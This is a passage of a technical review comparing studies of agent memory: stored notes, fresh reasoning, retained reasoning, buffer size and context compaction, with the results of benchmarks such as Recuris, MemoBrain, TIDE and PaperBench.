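| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3% | 5.6% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 72.2% | 77.8% |

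The weakest model got nothing from the log, while GPT-5.4 did almost as well with it as with the full system.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the record itself in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. Their system, Recuris, lists the current task's goals as pending, done or blocked, and marks a goal done only when a tool result confirms it. They tested it on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with four attempts at each. The plain agent succeeded 58.1% of the time, and adding the goal list raised this to 82.0%. Adding only a store of skills from earlier tasks gave 60.1%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and adding both gave 83.6%.

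Every version made roughly nine in ten of the lookups that the tasks required, so the plain agent had most of the facts it needed. But it finished without making any required change in 42% of the runs that called for a change to the retailer's records, compared with 16% for the full system. Removing only the component that controls how the agent sees the goal list lowered the full system's score by 17.3 points, so the visible record itself mattered in this case.

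Two things limit the result. On 50 airline tasks, the goal list's gain was 4.0 points, with an interval that includes zero, and removing the display made no measurable difference. The list and its checks were also revised repeatedly after failures on other tasks, and before that revision the whole memory layer produced no measurable gain on the four models tested. The format of a store that holds only the current task's state may therefore still depend on lessons from earlier tasks.

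### Notes in place of the history

The agent in *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) browses an offline copy of Wikipedia by clicking, typing and scrolling. At each step, its 7-billion-parameter model receives only the question, the current page, its past actions and its stored conclusions. When a page contains something useful, the model writes a conclusion between two markers, and the harness stores it.

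Across six question sets, the agent answered an average of 34.8% of questions correctly without stored conclusions and 39.2% with them, when allowed up to 30 steps. Accuracy rose by 4.6 and 4.9 points on the two sets of mostly single-fact questions and by between 2.0 and 7.2 points on the four multi-link sets. Storing conclusions therefore helped with both kinds of question, with no clear extra benefit for chained reasoning. It also saved steps, since the agent scored 34.2% with stored conclusions and a limit of 6 steps, about the same as without them and a limit of 30.

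This is a weak test, because an agent without the store loses the contents of every page it leaves. A more demanding test let the agent keep all the earlier pages. With a limit of 6 steps, the agent scored 33.4% with stored conclusions and all the earlier pages, and 34.2% with stored conclusions and only the current page. Dropping the earlier pages did not lower its score, at least on short runs.

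In *MemoBrain*, Qian, Cao and Liu (2026) tried the same exchange on much longer searches. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, works alongside the agent. After each stretch of the agent's work, this model writes a short entry recording the sub-problem, the information used and the outcome, and links it to the earlier entries it depends on.

When the agent's context reaches a set size, the second model shortens it. It folds a finished line of work by replacing all the entries that led to a conclusion with the conclusion. It also flushes failed or outdated attempts, reducing each to a brief note to keep the agent from repeating it. In one example, a map of 482 tokens stood for 17,268 tokens of work.

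Qian and colleagues added this memory to two existing agents and tested them on GAIA (general assistant questions), WebWalker (questions that require following links between pages) and BrowseComp-Plus (hard research questions over a fixed set of pages). The arrows run from the agent alone to the agent with MemoBrain:

| Agent | GAIA | WebWalker | BrowseComp-Plus | Searches per BrowseComp-Plus question |
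|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 63.1% → 71.8% | 58.2% → 66.5% | 48.2% → 55.1% | 25.6 → 24.6 |
| DeepResearch-30B | 68.9% → 74.5% | 68.2% → 69.6% | 51.9% → 60.4% | 17.1 → 27.1 |

The agents did better with MemoBrain even though they worked within 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, while DeepResearch-30B without it had 128,000. GLM-4.6 improved while searching slightly less, so extra searching cannot explain its gain. DeepResearch-30B made 58% more searches, which may account for much of its improvement, as with the search agents that Xia and colleagues gave summaries. In a smaller test on 100 questions, deleting failed attempts or removing steps at random did much worse than folding and flushing, so shortening the prompt was evidently not enough by itself.

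### What else changes with the memory

Adding a memory system changes an agent's instructions, number of model calls and number of tokens, as well as what it remembers. The rest of the harness can matter just as much. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which concerns lessons carried between tasks, compares two agents that used the same model on the same benchmark. Without memory, one scored 79.8 and the other 72.0. Anyone who compared their scores with memory on could have attributed to memory a difference that came from the harness.

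The remedy is to change only the memory. *TIDE* (2026) defines a Memory Index on this principle, where *P* is the agent's performance:

$$\text{Memory Index} = P_{\text{with memory}} - P_{\text{without memory}}$$

The index compares the same agent in the same environment with and without memory, and it is negative when memory hurts performance. Without memory, the agent sees only the task and the latest observation, so a positive index shows that memory is better than no record of earlier steps, but not that notes are better than a full history.

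A comparison of memory policies can be unfair even when each has the same token limit. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tested five policies on eight programming tasks, with the same limit for every policy on a given task. The amount of stored text that reached the model still differed, and no two policies came within 10% of each other on all eight tasks. One policy also made 285 model calls to rate the importance of stored items, beyond the agent's own 198. Another made 169 extra calls to write summaries. The study counted repeated tool calls but had no valid measure of whether the agents fixed the bugs, so it is better evidence about fair comparison than about which policy works.

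MemoBrain is the least controlled of these comparisons. It adds a second trained model, which ran on two H100 chips beside the agent's four, and one of the two agents tested searched far more with it. BrowserAgent's test and those in *Push Your Agent* hold the model and the step limit fixed. The remaining problem in *Push Your Agent* is that the program helps the agent directly.

Recuris compared agents with the same model, tools, tasks and interaction budget. Its goal list reduced the tokens used per successful task from 116,000 to 102,000. Because far more attempts succeeded, these figures imply that the agent used about 24% more tokens per attempt.

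The SLEUTH experiments control best for token use. On four-link questions, SLEUTH used 1.33 times as many tokens as ReAct and took almost the same number of steps, 10.7 against 10.3. The free-form scratchpad used 1.29 times as many tokens as ReAct but did not improve accuracy. Reflexion, with its second attempt, used twice as many and scored 42.2%. The plain list of sourced facts used only 6% more tokens than ReAct and improved accuracy by 7.9 points. Extra tokens therefore do not explain the result. But a SLEUTH agent reconsiders its evidence every time it writes out its notes, and these tests do not separate the benefit of doing so from the benefit of having the notes to read.

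## What do stored notes add when the agent reasons afresh at each step?

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated the benefit of having notes to read from the benefit of thinking again before acting, which the SLEUTH tests had not done. They kept or removed an agent's earlier notes and reasoning, and either let it reason before each action or made it act at once. In their main test, fresh reasoning prevented most of the agent's mistakes and old reasoning added little. However, the agent could always see the full history of the task, unlike many agents with memory buffers.

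### A task in which the facts keep changing

The agent works in a toy file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in either the `/logs` or `/archive` folder and is either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

The opening message gives the starting state of every lock. Three times in an episode, after commands 2, 4 and 6, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next message names that file but doesn't give its new state. If `beta.log` starts locked, one toggle unlocks it, so the agent can safely move it, and a second toggle locks it again. The agent can check a lock with `stat`, but that uses a turn.

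Some agents reason before each command, while others must write the command immediately. The prompt keeps one of three records of the agent's earlier turns: its commands alone, its commands and visible replies, or its commands, visible replies and full reasoning. The visible replies usually contain a short note, such as "beta.log is unlocked". Every version of the prompt keeps all the file system's messages, so the agent can always work out which files are currently locked.

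The violation rate *V* is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in `/logs` that target a locked file. Mouseli and Moayedi define the effect of generating reasoning and the effect of retaining it as differences in this rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning, commands kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, commands kept})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning, commands kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, everything kept})$$

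They ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B, two open models with about 8 and 9 billion parameters:

| Fresh reasoning | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning cut the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining that reasoning cut it by 0.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 95% confidence, the effect of retention was at most 7.6% as large as the effect of generation. For Qwen3.5-9B, generation cut the rate by 10.4 points and retention by 1.4, with a much looser upper bound of 44% on the relative effect of retention.

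Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without it, so the reasoning agents did not avoid violations by doing less. Retention also had a benefit that the violation rate does not measure. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's task success from 53% to 65%, largely because the agent more often finished with the report locked.

The agent also reasoned more briefly when it could see its earlier reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per turn when the prompt kept only its commands and about 3,600 when it kept everything. The agent seems to have used its earlier reasoning to avoid repeating work, though its violation rate hardly changed.

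### Where old notes do help

Stored notes helped much more when the agent could not reason afresh. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decision points per model and had the model choose the next command, varying how much of its earlier text it was given. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 5.25 violations per 100 decisions when given only its earlier commands, 1.50 when also given its replies, and 1.25 when given its full reasoning too. The short notes in the replies therefore provided nearly all of the benefit. With fresh reasoning, the corresponding figures were 0.50, 0.25 and zero.

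Some of this improvement came from caution, since the agent did less of the job when it relied on its notes. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it kept everything but did not reason afresh, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and kept only its commands. It rarely broke the rule in either case.

If notes can sometimes replace fresh reasoning, an agent could save time by reasoning at only some steps. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains agents to decide at each turn whether to reason.

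Old reasoning also helped more in longer tasks. In episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B violated the rule in 4.6% of its attempts when the prompt kept only its commands, even though it reasoned afresh each time. Keeping everything lowered this to 1.7%, a reduction of 2.8 points before rounding (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). Keeping only the replies gave 4.8%, so the short notes that had helped the agent when it did not reason were not enough here. The experiment did not establish whether the larger benefit of old reasoning came from the extra turns, the extra toggles or the longer prompt.

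### When a note goes out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when a later event makes an agent's correct note wrong. For each model, they found 75 points at which the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked and 75 at which it had correctly noted that a file was locked. They ran each case twice, once unchanged and once with a message announcing that the background job had toggled that file's lock.

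These are the counts for Qwen3-8B in the 75 cases where the note recorded the file as unlocked:

| Fresh reasoning | Notes in prompt | Moves the file while it is unlocked | Moves it after a toggle locks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 36 | 31 |
| Yes | No | 36 | 19 |
| Yes | Yes | 52 | 21 |

Without fresh reasoning, the notes made the agent much more likely to move the file, which was useful while the file was unlocked. But the agent barely reacted when the lock status changed. It moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes and in only 10 without them, even though the announcement was in the latest message.

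Update sensitivity summarises how well the agent's actions follow such changes. Let *L*₀ and *L*₁ be the number of cases in which it moves the file without and with a toggle that locks it, and let *U*₀ and *U*₁ be the same counts for a toggle that unlocks it. Over all 150 cases,

$$\text{update sensitivity} = \frac{(L_0 - L_1) + (U_1 - U_0)}{150}$$

An agent scores 1 for sensitivity if it always moves the file when it is unlocked and never when it is locked, and 0 if it ignores the toggles. With its notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 3 cases while it was locked and in 9 after it was unlocked. Its sensitivity was (5 + 6)/150, or 0.07. Fresh reasoning raised this to 0.33.

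Notes and fresh reasoning worked better together than either did alone. Among agents that reasoned, keeping the notes raised sensitivity by 0.14. The table shows 52 safe moves with notes and 36 without, with about the same number of unsafe moves.

For Qwen3.5-9B, however, notes did not increase unsafe moves when the model acted without fresh reasoning. It moved the newly locked file in 17 cases with its notes and 20 without them. Fresh reasoning helped this model too. With both reasoning and notes, it moved the file only once, and in 36 of the 75 cases it checked the lock instead.

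Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves with both reasoning and notes. In all 21, the job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the agent wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In eleven, the agent even wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". The model apparently confused the new event with the old one. In a fresh run of the test, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when the experimenters labelled each announcement with its position, such as "Event after command 4", and told the agent that each line was a separate event. The labels made no clear difference to the agent that didn't reason. Numbering the events in a buffer may therefore help an agent that reasons about them.

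### A correct table is not enough

If fresh reasoning helps only by working out the current locks, a buffer that always held the correct locks should do just as well. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with 400 saved prompts per model. In one version, they inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the agent wrote its command. In another, they inserted as many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens, to see whether extra text alone would help. Qwen3-8B gave these results:

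| Text before the command | Attempts | Attempts on locked files | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Dots | 58 | 27 | 47% |
| Accurate table | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 | 6% |

The table made each attempt less likely to be a violation but increased the total number of violations. With the table, the agent checked locks 18 times instead of 155 and tried to move many more files, often including files the table listed as locked. For Qwen3.5-9B, the violation rate was 40% with no text, 16% with the table and 4% with the model's own reasoning.

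An accurate record was therefore not enough to make an agent follow the rule when it acted without reasoning first. The experiment did not test an agent that had the table and could also reason about it, which is how most agents would use a buffer.

Reasoning also connects the facts to a decision, and the agent follows that decision closely. In a swap test, the experimenters made two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They had the model reason about each copy, then swapped the reasoning between them. With its original reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. With the reasoning from the unlocked copy, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the prompt listed the file as locked. Qwen3.5-9B also moved the locked file after the swap, in 41 of 104 pairs.

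Swapping the reasoning also changed Qwen3-8B's actions when the model had to infer the lock from a toggle. It moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Swapping made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B in this harder version, but that model rarely moved the unlocked file even with its own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which tests an agent in a simple grid world, also reports that changing the reasoning text can strongly redirect the agent's actions.

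Changing only the facts in the reasoning had almost no effect. When the experimenters reversed the explicit statements about the file's lock and left everything else alone, the agent's decision whether to move the file changed in only one pair. In one edited example, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but still ended with "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The agent seems to act on the conclusion it has reached, even when the facts written above no longer support it.

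A similar pattern appears when the wording of stored notes varies. In the test on 400 decisions without fresh reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 39 violations with no notes, 24 when it saw only sentences that stated a lock, and 8 when it saw only sentences that combined a lock with an action, such as a plan to check or move the file. Qwen3-8B made 14 violations with the lock-only sentences and 9 with the combined ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that won't reason again may therefore need notes on what to do as well as what is true, though notes on what to do can also go out of date.

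### The model's answers and its actions

Asking the agent about a file might seem a good way to find out what it will do. Mouseli and Moayedi appended the question "Is f currently locked?" to the saved prompts, with the file's name in place of f, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

They scored the answers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher *s* than a randomly chosen unlocked one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

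Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files whose last written lock value was still current, but only 0.28 on files where later toggles had reversed that value. On the reversed files, it ranked a locked file below an unlocked one 72% of the time, because its answers tended to match the old value. Its own reasoning raised the score on these files from 0.28 to 0.77. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.85 on current values and 0.56 on outdated ones, and reasoning did not improve its score on outdated values.

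Even a correct answer is a poor guide to the agent's next action, which matters to anyone who hopes to monitor an agent by questioning it. In the main episodes, Qwen3-8B without reasoning made 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last written value was "locked" and no toggle had followed. In such cases, the model's answers on the saved prompts were almost always right, so it could probably have identified most of these files as locked, yet it tried to move them.

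The answer and the command also depend on different parts of the prompt. The experimenters copied the model's internal values from a prompt with a locked file into an otherwise identical prompt with the file unlocked, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. In the middle layers, copying the values at the question's tokens changed the answer most. Copying the values across the rest of the history changed the command much more than the answer.

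### Other models and tasks

These results come from two small models by one developer, in a simulation with four files. Other studies that removed old reasoning but kept actions and tool results show that the effect of retaining reasoning is not always small.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight models on multi-turn tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They deleted the reasoning from earlier user turns and let the agent keep its reasoning within the current turn:

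| Model | Success with old reasoning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Qwen3-8B again managed without its old reasoning, but Baichuan-M2-32B almost stopped working. Missing facts are unlikely to explain this, since all the tool results were still in the prompt. In one example, the Baichuan agent made a single call and then produced nothing more. Li and colleagues suggest that old reasoning helps some models stay on track, even when they don't need it to recall facts. The standard chat format for Qwen3 removes old reasoning, so these models may have learned to work without it, but neither study tests that explanation.

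An agent may also need more tool calls even when its success rate stays the same. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its earlier reasoning, but it made 6 tool calls with that reasoning and 410 without it.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's multi-turn results on the same benchmark by about 3% to 5%. If those are percentage points, this conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, whose 95% interval has an upper limit of a 2.2-point gain. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the developer's report on another family of models, also describes consistent gains from keeping old reasoning, especially in deep search and software engineering.

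The effect of keeping earlier reasoning depends on the task as well as the model. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) had agents continue from the same point with or without their earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, four models scored between 9 and 23 percentage points lower without it. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the Qwen3 models did about equally well either way. But gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and only 3 with it, although the experimenters used a custom prompt format for that model.

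Old text can reduce accuracy when it contains mistakes. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models were less accurate when they received school maths problems one piece at a time, and removing their own earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some conversations, a detail the model had invented early on led to a wrong final answer.

The results may be mixed because old reasoning matters when it holds a conclusion that appears nowhere else. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 265 points at which a harness could discard old reasoning, using DeepSeek V4 Flash on programming, office, security and web tasks. At 52 of these points, a plan or conclusion existed only in the agent's reasoning, and the agent later replanned, reasoned further or worked something out again in 67.3% of cases. At the others, the agent had already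 put its conclusions into files or code, or they appeared in tool results, and the rate was 36.2%. Comparing points within the same task narrowed the gap to 19.8 percentage points (interval 1 to 37).

Wang and colleagues also deleted the agent's old reasoning midway through an office task. Deleting all of it cut the score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping only the latest piece preserved the score. In another set of runs, the score after full deletion was 0.815, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Once the agent had written its code to disk, clearing its reasoning left the score at 0.759, although the agent then wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning. Across 80 complete tasks, however, removing all old reasoning raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.718.

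### When the history is gone

An agent that reasons afresh at each step can use only the information in its context. Suppose the harness in the file-lock task removed the opening message but kept the announcement that the job had toggled `beta.log`. The agent could not then work out whether the file was locked. It would need a note of the original value or an extra turn to check.

Agents do check when they can. In another test by Wang and colleagues, the agent had run a command and received an error message. When the message stayed in the prompt, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine runs. When they hid it, the agent used the command line again in all nine and got the same error.

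Checking does not always make up for lost observations. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with 150 runs per setting. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when the harness kept only the standing instructions and the four most recent messages. When the harness also kept the agent's written plan, the agent succeeded in 20.7% of runs, so the plan did not replace the lost observations. Mehta and Datta call this result descriptive and give no intervals.

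Neither study removed the history and then varied fresh reasoning and stored notes separately. Mouseli and Moayedi did vary them separately, but with the history in place. The figures of 20.9 and 0.5 points therefore cannot be applied to agents whose harness clears old tool results, where a note may hold the only copy of a fact.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which the fact never appears in the visible history. When a model hosts a game of Hangman, it chooses a secret word and then answers guesses about its letters. If the harness discards the reasoning in which the model chose the word, several words may fit the conversation. The model sees the same prompt whichever of those words it chose, as with two histories that shorten to the same note, so it cannot guarantee consistent answers while keeping the word secret.

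After four turns, Baldelli and colleagues asked the model to reveal its word. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether the secret was that word or one of several others that also fitted. Qwen3-32B confirmed its own word and no other in 4% of games when the harness discarded its reasoning, and in 94% when the harness kept it all. The figure was 92% when the harness instead had the model keep a short private note and rewrite it every turn. These notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Four existing memory systems scored between 2% and 6% with the same model, because they were built to store what appeared in the conversation and the secret word never appeared there.

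The note helped Qwen3-32B less in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. It scored 12% without a note and 18% with one, and it often failed by naming the illness outright. How the note was updated also mattered. When Qwen3-32B had to decide for itself when to rewrite its note in Hangman, its score fell from 92% to 12%.

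## How large should the buffer be?

A larger buffer is more likely to contain the fact an agent needs, but it also adds more irrelevant text to the model's input. No single size is best. Large buffers impair some models much less than others, and experiments on window size, store size and read size have produced different results.

### An invented example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the buffer holds *K* entries and the model sees all of them at every step. Let the chance that the buffer contains the needed fact be 1 − *e*^(−*K*/10), and let the chance that the model then uses it correctly be *e*^(−*K*/200). The agent succeeds when both happen:

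$$P(K) = \left(1 - e^{-K/10}\right) e^{-K/200}$$

| Entries | Buffer contains the fact | Model uses it correctly | Success | Success with a less distractible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 95% | 60% | 63% |
| 30 | 95% | 86% | 82% | 94% |
| 53 | 99.5% | 77% | 76% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 61% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 100% | 37% | 37% | 90% |

When the agent fails with ten entries, it is usually because the fact is missing from the buffer, whereas with 100 it is because the model overlooks the fact among the other entries. The last column uses 2,000 instead of 200 in the formula.

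Writing *a* for the 10 and *b* for the 200, the best size is

$$K^* = a \ln\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

This gives about 30 entries for the distractible model and 53 for the other. Making the model ten times harder to distract doesn't double the best size, but it makes an oversized buffer far less harmful, because the curve is almost flat beyond 53 entries.

An experiment can easily miss a peak like this one. An experimenter would need about 65 independent runs at each buffer size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 30 entries at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 30 and 50 entries would take about 1,300 runs at each size. Some of the studies below have only five or six runs per setting.

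The formula also assumes that the model always sees the whole buffer. If the agent searches its store instead, with store size *S* and read size *R*, success is a product of three probabilities:

$$P = P(\text{stored} \mid S) \times P(\text{returned} \mid S, R) \times P(\text{used} \mid R)$$

A larger buffer is more likely to contain the fact the agent needs, but the search then has more entries to choose from. Retrieving more entries at a time makes the search more likely to return that fact, though it also leaves the model with more irrelevant entries to ignore.

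### How much recent history to show

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. At each step it saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also save notes in a scratchpad, a key-value store and a searchable database, none of which had a set size limit.

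The experimenters also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times at each size. The agents with larger windows did worse. This is weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and its results varied widely. With the standard window, two of its five runs increased the agent's net worth, and the others failed early. The agents with small windows did not use their notes more than the others did.

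Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents failed because their context windows had filled up. Across nine models, the average day on which the window filled correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day on which sales stopped. They concluded that growing input length could not fully explain the failures.

However, that figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that would not show that full windows cause failure, since an agent that does little each day takes longer both to fill its window and to run into trouble.

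Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. Agents typically failed by assuming that an order had arrived on its expected date, trying to restock too early and misreading the resulting error. Sonnet also wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never read it back. A larger window would not obviously have fixed either problem.

*TIDE* measured the window in turns instead of tokens. Most of the benefit came from the five most recent turns, with little gain from showing more. The tasks were short, with scoring limits of 15 to 60 turns. In AlfWorld, a text-based household simulator, successful agents had usually seen an object only a few turns before they handled it, while failed runs more often had long gaps. This may explain why a few turns were enough, although an agent that is already lost will also tend to have long gaps.

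A window can be too short. Mehta and Datta's household agent, described earlier, succeeded less than half as often when its window held only the four most recent messages, which probably covered about two turns.

Whether history helps depends on what the agent can see at the current step. *TIDE* scores agents from 0 to 100, with more credit for solving tasks early. In AlfWorld, where the agent sees only part of the house at a time, all 17 models scored about 1 or lower without history. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid and the current observation contains everything it needs, history lowered the scores of seven models. Six lost less than 6 points, but Phi-4-reasoning lost 21.9.

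The supplier agent is in the same position as the household agent, because the page for supplier 20 doesn't show supplier 2's price. Either its window has to reach back to supplier 2's result or its store has to contain the price.

### When to shorten a long history

These windows are small compared with what current models allow. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A lower threshold means shorter prompts but more frequent summaries.

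The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program that it can run, without seeing the source code. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test.

The table gives the average number of compactions per run across the three benchmarks:

| Model | Context window | Compactions at 160,000 | Compactions at 380,000 | Effect on PaperBench score |
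|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.7 | None measurable |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,050,000 | 15.1 | 2.0 | None measurable |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 | 0.38 at 160,000, about 0.60 from 260,000 up |

The threshold made no clear difference to any of these models on ProgramBench, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely filled even the smallest window.

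A low threshold can save a lot of computation. If the history grows steadily from a short summary to the threshold, the average prompt is about half the threshold, or 80,000 tokens at the lowest setting and up to 190,000 at the highest. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could apparently work with the shorter prompts without a measurable drop in their scores. However, each compaction offsets some of the savings because it requires an extra summary and breaks the prompt cache.

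GPT-5.3-Codex may have done worse because it is an older model that writes poorer summaries or recovers less well from them. Or models built for million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary. Salle and colleagues could not separate these explanations. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. But in the Codex runs with the most compactions, the agent also kept repeating the same tests and rereading the same files, so the frequent compaction may have been partly a result of the agent's difficulties.

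The tested range is narrow. It covers 40% to 95% of GPT-5.3-Codex's window but only 16% to 38% of the million-token windows, and most harnesses wait until a window is at least 90% full. The experimenters did not test higher thresholds because the agents would rarely have reached them. Each PaperBench score also rests on about six runs, two for each of three papers. The results show that two strong models can do this work in 160,000 tokens, but the experiments did not test those models with 900,000 tokens in view.

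Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of shortening the history, all at the 160,000-token threshold. These are the PaperBench results:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its own summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, with older tool results cleared along the way | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Same, with the full history saved to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
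| Same, with old reasoning removed first | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the agent's own summary. The most relevant test for store size saved the full history to a file, so nothing was permanently lost and the agent could see from the summary where to look. This still did not help, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it, though the experiment does not show why. The agents either did not need the details missing from the summary or did not go back for them.

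The other results depended on the model. Removing old reasoning hurt GPT-5.4 but not the other two models. Summaries from Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, worked for Opus 4.6, which is from the same company, but not for either OpenAI model. A compaction method that works on one model therefore may not work on another.

Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks like these are unusually forgiving because the goal stays the same throughout and the agent's code remains on disk, where the agent can reread it after each compaction. The task files therefore act as a large store, so the size of the window matters less. The summaries also dropped some of the rules the agents had to follow, and the scores do not measure this loss.

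An agent with compaction can do badly on tasks that require most of the input. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where an answer depends on a few facts, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on almost every line of the input.

### How much to store

A clean test of store size would keep the window and the read size fixed while the store grew. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close, although its system reads documents and makes no tool calls. The model reads a long text in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it rewrites a single note of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers a question from the note alone. Training rewarded the model only for correct final answers.

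The 14-billion-parameter model answered 80.5% of questions correctly on texts of about 7,000 tokens and 71.1% on texts of 3.5 million tokens, which require about 700 rewrites. A very small store was enough for most questions, but the model knew the question before it started reading, and each answer depended on only a few facts. The supplier agent would be in a similar position if the buyer said at the start that only price mattered.

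Yu and colleagues tried notes of 256 to 4,096 tokens and found that performance changed little, with 1,024 a reasonable compromise. In a related test, they kept the combined length of the note and the chunk constant, so a longer note meant shorter chunks. The scores are averages over five sets of questions about long documents:

| Note | Chunk | 14-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
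|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 51.0% | 48.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 3,976 tokens | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| 3,072 tokens | 2,952 tokens | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,928 tokens | 48.5% | 45.3% |

Making the note four times as long lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 2.9 points, but size may not be the only cause. With the shortest chunks, the model rewrites its note about 2.6 times as often, and each rewrite can lose information. The standard training also used a 1,024-token note, which may have favoured that length.

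On a simpler test, the model had to find a number or code hidden in up to 512,000 tokens of text. It scored between 94% and 100% with all four note lengths, each of which is long enough to hold a single fact.

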